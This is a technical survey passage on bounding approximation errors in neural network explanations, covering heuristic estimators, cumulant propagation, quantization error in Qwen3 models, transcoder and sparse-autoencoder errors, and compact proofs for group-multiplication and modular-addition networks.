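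Number theorists reason this way about twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. Near one million, about one number in 14 is prime. If the primality of $n$ and $n+2$ were independent, both would be prime about one time in 190. But when $n$ is odd, so is $n+2$, which makes a pair more likely. Accounting for divisibility by 2, 3, 5 and so on changes the estimate to about one in 145. No one has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes, but such estimates match the counts very well.

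Christiano, Neyman and Xu use the term "heuristic estimator" for a procedure that turns a set of such arguments into a number. Each new argument can move the estimate in either direction, whereas a valid proof stays valid whatever else someone discovers. A person who reports only the correlations that make a model look safe could therefore push the estimate towards a false answer. Their main open problem is to define an estimator that accepts good arguments of this kind but not spurious ones.

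Gross and colleagues cite this work when they suggest replacing worst-case ablations with "typical-case heuristic guarantees". The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies such estimates, funded their project.

### Estimating a network's output from its weights

ARC now measures its methods against random sampling. Running a network on random inputs accounts for every cancellation between its components, and the error of the average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, however deep the network is. An estimate based on the weights is therefore only useful if it is more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation. *ARC progress update matching sampling* (2025) credits most of the organisation's progress that year to pursuing this goal. *Low probability estimation* describes a conjecture, the "matching sampling principle", that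 an algorithm exploiting a network's structure can estimate anything at least as well as sampling can.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method called cumulant propagation. Cumulants are numbers that describe a distribution. The first is the mean, the second is the variance (or the covariance, for several quantities), and the higher ones measure departures from a normal distribution. The method starts with normally distributed inputs and follows the cumulants through the layers:

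1. At a weight matrix, it calculates the new cumulants from the old ones. This step adds no error, because the cumulants of a weighted sum follow directly from those of its terms.
2. At an activation function, it approximates the cumulants of the output, using only a limited set of them.
3. It repeats these steps until it reaches the output, where the first cumulant is the estimated mean.

For a single ReLU whose input $x$ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the mean output is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or 0.399. This can be calculated without sampling, which would need about 21,000 inputs to reach a typical error of 1%.

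Correlations matter as soon as several units share an input. Suppose one unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, another computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, and the next layer subtracts the second from the first. Each unit has a variance of 0.34, so assuming independence gives the difference a variance of 0.68. But the difference is $x$, whose variance is 1. If another ReLU follows, its mean output is estimated as 0.33 instead of 0.40. Tracking the covariance of the two units, which is −0.16, corrects the variance to $0.68 + 2\times0.16 = 1$. Similarly, leaving out a higher cumulant means assuming that a more complicated correlation is absent.

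The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the method, which never runs the network, is more accurate than sampling for wide networks, both in theory and in experiments. Winer's *Mechanistic Understanding of Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) reports that the method needs substantially fewer arithmetic operations than sampling to reach the same mean squared error.

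These results apply to networks with random weights, before any training. The theorem guarantees accuracy on average over the random weights as the width grows. In a wide random network, each unit adds up many weakly related terms, so its input is close to normally distributed and the higher cumulants are small. Training can create the correlations that the method leaves out. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* presents the result as an early step towards beating sampling on any trained network.

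### Replacing the Max-of-4 remainders with noise

Gross and colleagues tested the presumption of independence directly on a small trained network. They replaced the entries of the four query-key remainders with random values and multiplied the new matrices together. In one version, they drew the values without replacement from the remainders' own entries, which keeps the distribution of entries but destroys their arrangement. In the other, they drew the values from a normal distribution. They repeated the test 100 times.

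| Remainders | Largest row difference of the product |
|---|---|
| Random, drawn from the real entries | 1.31 (standard deviation 0.13) |
| Random, drawn from a normal distribution | 1.31 (standard deviation 0.14) |
| The trained model, seed 123 | 1.85 |
| Proven bound from the repeated row-difference inequality | 97.06 |

The real value is about four standard deviations above the random average, so the arrangement of the entries almost certainly matters.

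The extra error is concentrated in one part of the matrix. For random remainders of the same size, the $\sqrt n$ estimate predicts a Frobenius norm of 10.7 for the product. The actual norm is about 12, which is 12% higher than predicted, while the largest row difference is 41% higher. The largest entries are in the corner where the query and the key are both large numbers. Gross and colleagues attribute this pattern to the wider gaps between the top two numbers in such inputs.

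This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it. One test would be to train models on inputs whose two largest numbers are equally far apart at every size, and see whether the large errors in that corner disappear.

Assuming independence underestimates the error by a factor of 1.4, whereas the bound from the repeated inequality overestimates it by a factor of 52. The estimate under independence (1.31) and the actual error (1.85) are both at most about a quarter of a one-step difference between tokens, so either figure leads to the same conclusion about the model.

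The random test covers only seed 123, and the estimate may be worse for other models. The row difference averages 1.99 across the 151 models, with a standard deviation of 0.68. The product of the remainders' Frobenius norms has a standard deviation of only 5%, so most of the variation in the row difference must come from how the entries are arranged. If random remainders would also give a row difference of about 1.3 in the other models, the estimate is too low by a factor of 1.5 on average, and by a factor of 2 for a model one standard deviation above the average.

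A safety factor of 4 could cover errors of this size. It raises the random average to 5.2, which is nearly five standard deviations above the average model and below the 5.67 that Gross and colleagues proved by partly multiplying out the matrices. Using 5.2 in an otherwise rigorous proof should give an accuracy bound close to the 67.5% average of the low-rank QK proofs, compared with 31.6% when the proof uses the repeated inequality. But the factor of 4 is based on experience with these models, and the result would be a proof only if the assumption about the remainders were true.

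### Rare inputs

The main objection to average-case estimates is that they can't exclude rare inputs on which the errors align. Suppose an output's error is a sum of 100 terms, each an input coordinate of 1 or −1 multiplied by a coefficient of 0.01 or −0.01 that the weights determine. The error is typically 0.1 on random inputs, but it is 1 on the one input whose signs all match those of the coefficients. Random testing would find that input about once in $10^{30}$ attempts, but someone who can read the weights can write it down immediately.

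A large number of possible inputs doesn't by itself make such an alignment likely. The earlier example had $10^{47}$ possible ten-token texts. If the errors on these inputs behaved like independent draws from a normal distribution, the largest would be about 15 standard deviations. With 1,000 terms of equal size, full alignment would require an error of about 32 standard deviations, so it would almost certainly never occur. The danger comes from correlations that make large errors much more common than a normal distribution predicts, and the estimate assumes there are none.

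An example in the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* shows both the benefit and the risk. Suppose a model fails only when three conditions hold together, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, failures have a probability of $10^{-18}$, and estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million samples, compared with about $10^{18}$ to observe a failure directly. But if the conditions always occur together, failures have a probability of one in a million. Presuming independence would then underestimate the failure probability by a factor of a trillion, and sampling the conditions separately would not reveal the error.

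The objection is weaker for the attention remainder in Max-of-4, because the row difference already takes the worst case over all 4,096 query-key pairs. This reasoning doesn't apply to nonlinear layers.

Defenders of average-case estimates can reply that many uses need only typical performance. Dahlqvist, Salvia and Constantinides (2019) argue this for rounding in *A Probabilistic Approach to Floating-Point Arithmetic*, since the worst case may be so rare that no one ever encounters it. They calculate the distribution of rounding errors from the distribution of inputs, and find that several common input distributions give nearly the same error distribution. About three quarters of the errors are less than half the maximum. An engineer can then ask for an error limit that holds with 99.9% probability instead of one that always holds.

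The guarantees that Gross and colleagues seek are also averages. If aligned errors made a model fail on one input in a million, its accuracy would fall by only 0.0001 percentage points. That drop hardly matters when measuring how much of a network an explanation accounts for, but a model that answers a billion requests a day would fail a thousand times daily, and more often if someone were searching for the inputs that cause failures.

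## How errors accumulate in trained language models

Researchers have measured how errors combine in trained networks by injecting noise, rounding weights and replacing layers with explanations. The accumulated error is typically far smaller than the bound given by a product of Lipschitz constants, but it depends heavily on the direction of the errors.

### Noise that fades with depth

In *Stronger Generalization Bounds for Deep Nets via a Compression Approach* (2018), Arora, Ge, Neyshabur and Zhang added random noise to the input of one layer in a trained image classifier and tracked it through the later layers. The noise had the same norm as the input vector, but its size relative to the activations fell quickly from layer to layer.

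They explained this with a quantity called the layer cushion. For a layer with weight matrix $A$, the cushion is the largest number $\mu$ such that

$$\|Ax\| \ge \mu\,\|A\|_F\,\|x\|$$

for every input $x$ that the layer receives on the training examples. A random vector of length $L$ in $n$ dimensions typically leaves the matrix with length $\|A\|_F L/\sqrt n$. Dividing one by the other shows that the noise shrinks relative to the signal by a factor of at least $\mu\sqrt n$. With a width of 1,024 and a cushion of 0.1, that is 3.2 per layer.

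The argument covers only noise in random directions. An error that points the same way as real inputs is stretched as much as they are and doesn't fade. The cushion is also measured on training examples, so it isn't guaranteed to hold for other inputs.

Some layers may remove errors altogether. Hänni, Mendel, Vaintrob and Chan, in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), construct error-correcting layers for networks that store more features than they have dimensions. Their features are either on or off, so a layer can push a noisy value back towards 0 or 1. A simple function that does this is

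$$c(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 0.5) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1.5).$$

A layer that turns every value up to 0.25 into 0 and every value from 0.75 upwards into 1, and doubles differences between those points, has a Lipschitz constant of 2. In a chain of 12 such layers, the first layer removes any error smaller than 0.25, but the layer recursion allows the same error to grow 4,096-fold.

### Rounding errors from layer to layer

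Quantization offers a test on full-sized language models, because it changes every weight matrix at once. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, compared models with their quantized versions block by block. Let $F$ be a block of the original model and $h$ the values that enter it, and let $\tilde F$ and $\tilde h$ be their quantized counterparts. The error leaving the block is

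$$\tilde F(\tilde h) - F(h) = \underbrace{F(\tilde h) - F(h)}_{\text{propagated}} + \underbrace{\tilde F(h) - F(h)}_{\text{newly introduced}} + \text{interaction}.$$

The interaction is the remainder after subtracting the other two terms. The defect in the layer recursion uses the approximation's own values and combines the newly introduced error with the interaction.

Zhou and colleagues measure errors by their squared length relative to the squared length of the correct values. If $R_l$ is the relative squared error entering block $l$, $Q_l$ is the newly introduced part and $G_l$ is the gain, the factor by which the block multiplies the error it receives, then

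$$R_{l+1} \approx G_l R_l + Q_l.$$

This resembles the layer recursion, but it uses measured gains and adds the squared lengths of the old and new errors, which is correct when they are perpendicular. If 36 layers each add an error of equal length and every gain is 1, the final error is 6 times as long as one layer's error, whereas the triangle inequality would allow up to 36 times.

The researchers applied this to five Qwen3 language models with weights rounded to 3 bits. Propagated error was the largest part at every depth, and the interaction was comparatively small. In the two smallest models, errors grew through a long stretch of middle layers. In the larger models, the gain mostly stayed near 1, apart from isolated peaks, so errors changed little instead of fading as they did in the image classifier. If the correct values grow, an error can grow in absolute terms while the gain stays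 at 1.

The approximate formula accounted for 98% of the variation in the observed errors (on a logarithmic scale) on a commonsense benchmark and 92% on mathematical word problems. This fit is evidence that the omitted overlaps between errors are small or cancel. However, the gains come from the same runs as the errors, so the fit is not an independent prediction.

The effect on performance depends on model size and precision. The table gives the share of above-chance accuracy that each Qwen3 model keeps when a method called GPTQ rounds its weights:

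| Parameters | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 70.8% | 30.6% | 6.3% |
| 1.7 billion | 80.7% | 44.2% | 3.6% |
| 4 billion | 95.4% | 72.4% | 2.5% |
| 8 billion | 95.9% | 81.2% | 2.2% |
| 14 billion | 98.1% | 87.9% | 8.4% |

The larger models tolerate 3-bit rounding because they introduce smaller errors and amplify them less. At 2 bits this advantage disappears.

The effect of a rounding error also depends on its direction. If rounding changes one row of a weight matrix by $\delta w$, the average squared error in that output is $\delta w^{\mathsf T}\Sigma\,\delta w$, where $\Sigma$ measures how strongly the layer's inputs point in each direction. At 3 bits, the 8-billion-parameter model keeps 38% of its above-chance accuracy with plain rounding and 91% with SpQR, a method whose errors are smaller and less aligned with the inputs. The same rounded weights produce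 larger relative errors on mathematical problems than on ordinary text, because the inputs from mathematical problems align more closely with the errors.

### Replacing one layer or all of them

Explanations usually leave out much more than careful rounding does. A cross-layer transcoder is a transcoder whose features can contribute to the MLP outputs of their own layer and every later one. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained several on a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters and 36 layers. Their best version left 27% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained, averaged over layers. Variance is a squared quantity, so the typical error was about half as large as the variation the transcoder was supposed to explain.

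The transcoder's error was largest in the middle layers. When every layer had the same number of active features, the unexplained share was 5% to 12% in the first few layers, above 40% in layers 15 to 19, and below 4% in the last. The transcoder receives the model's true values at each layer, so none of this error accumulated from earlier layers.

To find out what happens when errors do accumulate, someone has to run the replacements together. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, did this in a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They measured cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct next token, which was 2.71 for the original model. The table shows how much it rose with one transcoder per layer, trained to preserve the model's predictions:

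| Training | Test | Rise in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| One layer at a time | One layer replaced | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| One layer at a time | All four replaced | 0.56 to 0.99 |
| All four, each given true inputs | Same as training | 0.18 at 32 active features |
| All four, each given true inputs | Errors passed on | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| All four, errors passed on | Same as training | 0.32 at best |
| All four, errors passed on | Each given true inputs | 1.6 to 2.2 |

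Replacing all four layers raises cross-entropy about four to five times as much as replacing one, so the increases roughly add, with some extra from accumulated error. Even the single-layer increases are substantial. The original model's cross-entropy was 0.13 above its final value after 27% of its training compute, and 0.31 above it after 8%. By this measure, replacing all four layers is equivalent to losing more than 92% of the training compute. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a similar figure for GPT-4, where replacing a single layer with a sparse autoencoder of 16 million features left it equivalent to a model trained with 10% of the compute.

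The last four rows show that a small total error can be misleading. Transcoders trained with errors passing between them performed well together but poorly on true inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that these transcoders learned both to imitate the MLPs and to compensate for earlier transcoders' errors. The errors therefore cancel, as in the earlier chain of multiplications by 10.1 and 9.9. But an explanation of any one layer based on such a transcoder partly describes the other transcoders.

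In image models, the accuracy lost by replacing layers with approximations depends on which tokens the replacement covers. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) replaced all 12 MLP layers of a CLIP image model. When the layers were replaced only for the token that summarizes the image, accuracy on one benchmark stayed between 61.3% and 61.7%, compared with 61.65% originally. Replacing them for every token clearly lowered accuracy, and replacing early layers for the image patches lowered it most. Accuracy probably holds in the first case because the summary token still receives exact information from the untouched patches.

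The size of a layer's error doesn't reliably predict how much it harms the model's predictions. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active neurons in each MLP and trained a linear map to correct the result. They measured the effect on predictions with KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The pruned MLPs had a larger reconstruction error than transcoders but a smaller KL divergence. Adding more terms to the correction reduced the reconstruction error without improving the predictions, so some of what a transcoder reconstructs appears to have little effect on the output.

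### Error nodes and local replacement models

An error node holds what a dictionary (a sparse autoencoder or transcoder) fails to reconstruct on a particular input. If the true value is $y$ and the dictionary gives $\hat y$, the error node is $y - \hat y$. Researchers include these nodes in circuit diagrams so that later steps receive correct values.

Marks and colleagues (2025) severely disrupted a circuit by removing the error nodes for the residual stream, according to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026). The residual stream holds the sum of everything earlier layers have written to it, so an error there affects more than one layer's contribution.

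Ameisen and colleagues (2025) use error nodes to build a "local replacement model" for a single prompt. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), they replace the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, freeze the attention patterns and normalization factors at their values from the original run, and add an error correction at each layer. The resulting model matches the original model's values exactly on that prompt.

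This match holds by construction, since $\hat y + (y - \hat y) = y$ whatever $\hat y$ is. A transcoder that always outputs zero would match just as well, with the error nodes supplying the entire MLP output. The exact match is therefore not evidence that anyone understands the model. It can't shorten a proof either, because finding the corrections for a new prompt requires running the original network on it.

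A better measure of understanding is how much of the calculation avoids the error nodes. According to Shi and colleagues, Ameisen and colleagues tested this on an 18-layer model by tracing weighted paths from the input to the output:

| | One transcoder per layer | Cross-layer transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Influence along paths with no error node | 37% | 61% |
| Completeness score | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Average path length | 3.7 steps | 2.3 steps |

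The completeness score measures a similar share for individual connections instead of whole paths, and it barely differs between the two methods. Shi and colleagues suggest that the cross-layer transcoder does better because its paths are shorter and so have fewer chances to pass through an error node. A rough calculation supports this. If each step avoids an error node with a probability equal to the completeness score, the chance that a whole path avoids them is $0.78^{3.7}$, or 40%, for separate transcoders and $0.80^{2.3}$, or 60%, for the cross-layer one. Both are close to the measured values. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from describing the calculation in fewer steps.

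### Dictionary errors and random noise

The layer-cushion argument suggests that later layers would damp dictionary errors if those errors behaved like random noise. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, tested whether the errors behave this way in GPT-2 small. He replaced the residual stream, one layer at a time, with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, then with a random vector at the same distance from the true value. The reconstruction changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vector did, measured by KL divergence. For attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

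One possible cause was that errors at different tokens reinforced one another, since a dictionary may make similar mistakes throughout a text while the random vectors are independent. But when Gurnee tested this by changing only one token, the reconstruction was still more than twice as harmful as the random vector, so compounding across tokens can't be the main cause.

A reader suggested error correction as an explanation. On this account, later layers read the residual stream along particular feature directions, and readings below a threshold have little effect. A random vector is spread thinly over all directions, so it changes each reading too little to matter. A dictionary's error is concentrated in a few features and can push some readings past the threshold. Another reader objected that purely random noise is a poor comparison because real activations vary much more in some directions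 than in others.

Later work supports that objection. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) used random perturbations based on the covariance of real activations, so that they favoured the directions in which those activations vary most. Errors from ordinary sparse autoencoders had nearly the same effect as these perturbations. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) similarly found that moving from one activation towards another had almost the same effect whether the target was a real activation or its reconstruction. The errors seem harmful mainly because they lie in directions the network uses, where it damps perturbations least.

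*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* also lengthened the errors artificially. The effect on predictions was flat at first and then grew roughly in proportion to the length, which is expected if the network corrects small errors. Errors from autoencoders trained to preserve the model's predictions instead had little effect up to a length of about 50, after which the effect grew increasingly fast. This training apparently steers errors into directions where they have little effect on predictions until they exceed a certain size.

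Even with a good random baseline, dictionary errors aren't independent from one input to the next. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used linear regression to try to predict them from the true activation. In Shi and colleagues' summary, the regression explained 15% to 72% of the variation in an average coordinate of the error, and 70% to 95% of that in the error's squared length. Larger dictionaries mostly had large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones. Predictable errors are easier to correct, but they violate the independence assumption behind the square-root rule.

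### Many small weights

An explanation may also leave out a huge number of connections that each seem negligible. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, Anthropic, 2026) studies this in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The researchers calculated the model's virtual weights, which are the direct effects of one unit, such as a token or a transcoder feature, on another. Because all 331 million virtual weights pass through a residual stream only 256 numbers wide, some are interference, meaning that they have no useful effect or make predictions worse. For instance, the largest weight from the token "IN" to an output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data.

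They estimated each weight's effectiveness, the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without it, and then removed weights from the least effective upwards. They also reported the highest effectiveness among the removed weights at three points, which limits what the separate effects could add up to:

| Weights removed | Largest possible sum of separate effects | Actual rise in loss |
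|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0014 | 0.00015 |
| 70% | 0.012 | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.052 | 0.070 |

At 85%, removing the small-effect weights together did more damage than the sum of their separate effects, so some of those effects must reinforce one another. But the effects are far from fully aligned. Effectiveness grows with the square of a change in the model's scores, so 100 equal changes in the same direction would together have 10,000 times the effectiveness of one. The comparison is rough because effectiveness measures changes in the predictions, while the loss measures their accuracy.

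The model therefore still works without most of these weights, but the remaining set is far from simple. The 15% left after the last step amount to about 50 million, 17 times as many as the model has parameters. In a random sample, 47.6% of the virtual weights improved predictions on average, so a better way of ranking them probably wouldn't give a much shorter list. Turner, Wu and Batson suggest looking for a different set of basic units. Their model also keeps the transcoder's error as a separate correction, so these figures don't include the damage that omitting it would cause.

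### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

All these measurements are averages over particular sets of inputs, so a close match on one set may not carry over to another. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman et al. trained small transformers on tasks such as matching brackets, then simplified the models' internal representations with SVD or clustering. The simplified versions closely matched the originals on inputs like those in training but less closely on new kinds, such as more deeply nested brackets. In some cases the simplified version failed on new inputs that the original handled correctly, though in others it did better than the original.

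SVD could cause such a gap. Suppose one direction has the value 1 on one training input in a thousand and 0 on the rest. It adds only about 0.001 to the total variance, so a truncation that keeps the directions with the most variance will drop it. The average error on the training inputs hardly changes, but the simplified model is wrong whenever that direction matters, which may be on almost every input in a new set.

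More recent results show related gaps in language models. The transcoders in the four-layer model failed when their inputs changed from true values to slightly wrong ones, even though the kind of text stayed the same. After GPTQ rounded its weights to 3 bits, the Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters kept 70% of its above-chance accuracy on commonsense tasks but only 24% on reasoning tasks. Errors may do more damage on reasoning tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of unfamiliar inputs, but it shows that good results on one task may not carry over to another.

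### Measured damping and the worst case

The measured errors are spread over many directions and partly cancel, which helps explain why worst-case bounds are so loose. A proof cannot ignore the most harmful combinations of errors unless it shows that they never occur, and such combinations do exist in a trained language model.

Bushnaq and colleagues searched for them directly. Their method splits each weight matrix of the four-layer model into rank-one pieces and estimates which pieces matter for each input, on average about 205 of nearly 10,000 at each position in the text. The others should then be removable, wholly or partly, in any combination. Removing random amounts of them raised the cross-entropy only from 2.71 to 2.84. But when an optimization algorithm chose the amounts to do as much harm as possible, the damage grew with the length of the search:

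| Steps of the search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.8 |
| 160 | 25 |
| 320 | 40 |

For comparison, a model that ignored its input and gave 50,000 tokens equal probability would have a KL divergence of at most 10.8. The original model is the case where every piece is left in place. No proof can establish anything useful about the original model if it assumes only that each supposedly unimportant piece is somewhere between absent and fully present, because some of the networks that fit this description perform worse than uniform guessing.

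Bushnaq and colleagues don't consider complete robustness to such searches desirable, so the result doesn't necessarily count against their explanation. A guarantee, though, would require either ruling out the harmful combinations using further facts about the weights, or bounding each layer's gain for every error the explanation could make on any permitted input. Zhou and colleagues measured gains on 128 examples per task, using only the errors that rounding produced. Their measurements are good evidence about typical behaviour, but a layer that passed those errors on unchanged could still amplify a different error, or the same error in another text.

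## Explanations and models built so that errors can be bounded

A worst-case bound is loose because it leaves out facts about the network. Some researchers have looked for more structure in trained networks, so that less is left to bound. Others have trained or rebuilt networks so that even the worst-case error is small. This work has produced useful bounds, but so far only for small networks, narrow tasks, or models that predict noticeably less well.

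### A compact proof for group multiplication

The 120 ways of reordering five objects form a group called S5. Doing one reordering and then another gives a reordering called their product. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, trained 100 small networks to compute the product of two reorderings. Each network has one hidden layer of 128 ReLU units, and there are 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs.

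Earlier researchers had explained such networks in two ways. Chughtai et al. (2023) argued that the network represents each reordering as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. Stander et al. (2024) argued that each neuron responds to cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides the larger one. Wu and colleagues found the weight patterns behind both accounts in every network they examined, but they also found that neither account explained how the neurons work together.

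The missing piece was a small set of vectors that the group rearranges. For S5, the simplest such set is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, the counterpart of a tetrahedron's four corners in three. Let $\rho(x)$ be the matrix that rearranges the vectors according to the reordering $x$, and let $a$ be a fixed vector. For inputs $x$ and $y$, the neurons linked to the set $B$ add the following to the score of answer $z$:

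$$-\sum_{b,b'\in B} \big(b^{\mathsf T}\rho(z)\,b'\big)\;\mathrm{ReLU}\big[\,b^{\mathsf T}\rho(x)a - a^{\mathsf T}\rho(y)b'\,\big].$$

The sum covers all 25 pairs of vectors. Since $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$ only shuffle the vectors, relabeling the pairs removes $x$ and $y$ from inside the ReLU. The score then depends only on $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$, which leaves every object in place exactly when $z$ is the right answer. The right answer therefore leads by the same amount on all 14,400 inputs, so a single run can measure that lead.

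Real networks follow this formula only approximately, so the proof has to allow for the difference:

1. Build an idealized network whose weights follow the formula exactly.
2. Run it on one input to find the right answer's lead.
3. For every input, bound how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealized ones.
4. Count the input as correct if the lead is larger than that difference.

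A wrong explanation can't produce a false guarantee, because it only makes the idealized network a worse match and the bound weaker. The third step runs the hidden layers of both networks on every input, so it fully accounts for cancellation there. It uses norms only for the output layer, to avoid computing all 120 scores for each input. Norms are therefore used at one multiplication, compared with three for the Max-of-K remainders, so the overestimate has less chance to build up. The proof takes 0.75 seconds on average and brute force takes 2.20.

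For 45% of the networks, the proof guarantees an accuracy of at least 95%. Most of the others get a bound near 0%, although their true accuracy is about 100%. A proof based on cosets gives a bound of 0% for every network.

Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that 45 of the 100 depart from the explanation, in some cases because the vector $a$ varies from neuron to neuron and in others because some of the pairs are missing. The average bound for the other 55 networks is 91.7%.

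Experiments that altered the networks had not exposed the gaps in the coset explanation. Stander and colleagues had supported it with interventions such as swapping the weights for the two inputs or reversing their signs. Wu and colleagues repeated these on networks that add numbers modulo 53. The numbers modulo 53 form a group that contains no smaller groups except the trivial one, so the coset explanation can't apply. Each intervention still changed performance in the same direction as in the original experiments.

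Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their coset proof may contain unnecessarily pessimistic steps, so its vacuous bound doesn't show that the coset account is false. Their own explanation didn't fit 78% of the networks for the group of 60 rotations of an icosahedron. Their attempts to bound the loss instead of the accuracy produced no useful bounds for S5.

### An MLP that computes an integral

In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied networks that add numbers modulo 59, so that 58 + 3 gives 2. They fixed the attention weights, which leaves an MLP with 512 ReLU units as the only nonlinear step. Earlier researchers had found that these networks represent numbers as waves of a few frequencies and that the MLP doubles each frequency, but they had established the doubling by running the MLP on every input.

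Yip and colleagues found out how the doubling works. Each neuron mainly handles one frequency $k$. It reads a wave shifted by some angle $\phi_i$ and writes a wave shifted by almost exactly $2\phi_i$, and the angles are spread roughly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons therefore approximates an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\big[\cos(\tfrac k2(a+b)+\phi)\big]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi \;=\; \tfrac23\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big).$$

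The right-hand side is largest when $c$ is the correct sum of $a$ and $b$. Each neuron supplies one rectangle under the curve. The rectangle's height is the value of the curve at $\phi_i$, and its width comes from the neuron's weights.

This turns the question of how well the MLP works into a standard one about numerical integration. Yip and colleagues split ReLU into $x/2$ and $|x|/2$. The first part is linear, so ordinary matrix methods can handle it. For the second, the curve without the factor of one half has a slope of at most 2, so it differs from a rectangle by at most $2t$ at a distance $t$ from the rectangle's centre. The error in area for a centred rectangle of width $w$ is therefore at most $w^2/2$. This bound is the same for every $a$, $b$ and $c$, so one sum over the neurons covers all 3,481 inputs. The proof also allows for output angles that are not exactly $2\phi_i$, which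 takes one subtraction per neuron.

The table gives the error relative to the average size of the integral, for the four frequencies in the main network they studied:

| Frequency | True error | Proven bound | Effectivity index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 14 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 | 16 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 11 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 16 |

Yip and colleagues count any bound below 1 as non-vacuous, which is lenient because their "naive" bound is already 0.85. They trained 151 networks and found 100 in which every neuron's input and output have the same main frequency. In 82% of the cases from those networks, the true errors were all below 0.1, and the median bound in those cases was 0.40, about half the naive one. These figures concern part of the MLP's output and don't guarantee the network's accuracy.

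The bounds are loose partly because they again ignore cancellation. Overlapping rectangles count some area twice, and a nearby gap may offset this, but Yip and colleagues know of no quick way to calculate the offset. At frequency 12, the angles are 0.054 apart on average. Perfectly even rectangles of that width would have a bound of about 0.20 by the same formula, so most of the 0.70 bound comes from irregular rectangles and inexact angles.

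The study also found that the second-largest frequency in neurons' inputs, which a truncation would have discarded as noise, strengthens the right answer on inputs where the main signal nearly vanishes. The main frequency explains more than 96% of the variance in most neurons' inputs, but the second is almost always twice the main one, and its shift follows a regular pattern. Small remainders can therefore have structure, although nobody has found a comparable pattern in the Max-of-K remainders.

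### Why a shared structure helps

Knowing how components fit together can give a tighter error bound than describing each one accurately. Suppose one matrix rotates a vector by 31 degrees and the next rotates it back. If an explanation describes them as 30-degree rotations in opposite directions, each accurate to within 1 degree, a proof has to allow for a net rotation of up to 2 degrees, or 200 degrees after a hundred such pairs. If the explanation instead says that the second matrix undoes the first, which can be checked by comparing the two angles in each pair, the net rotation is zero for any number of pairs.

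Wu's and Yip's explanations both contain such relationships. In the group network, the same vectors $b$ and $b'$ appear in a neuron's two sets of input weights and in its output weights. In the addition network, each output angle is twice the input angle. A low-rank approximation of each matrix could reproduce the weights closely without capturing either relationship, and the proof would then have to allow for combinations of weights that the network doesn't contain. The coset explanation had this weakness because it described a pattern in each neuron's weights but left open many choices of weights, including some that would make the network fail.

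Checking such a relationship takes little computation because it holds neuron by neuron. The proof must still bound the worst-case deviations from it, but these can be small compared with the correct answer's margin over the alternatives. Finding the relationship is harder. Both tasks have exact symmetries that mathematicians already understood, so one run or one integral can represent thousands of inputs. Most of what a language model does has no known symmetry of this kind.

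### Splitting weights into removable parts

Parameter decomposition searches for structure without assuming a particular algorithm. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts. Unlike an SVD, the sum can have more parts than the matrix has rows, and training determines the parts.

For each input, a small auxiliary network gives every part an importance $g$ between 0 and 1. The method multiplies each part by a random number between $g$ and 1, so a part with an importance of 1 never changes and one with an importance of 0 may vanish, shrink or remain. Training pushes the parts to sum to the original weights and the altered network to reproduce the original output, while keeping the importances as low as possible. The 2025 experiments used only toy models, most with known mechanisms.

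The 2026 version, from Bushnaq and colleagues, produced the decomposition of the four-layer language model described earlier, in which an optimization algorithm could find very harmful combinations of parts. It stores the difference between each matrix and the sum of its parts as a remainder, so the parts and remainder always add up to the original weights. It trains against removals chosen to do as much damage as possible, as well as random ones.

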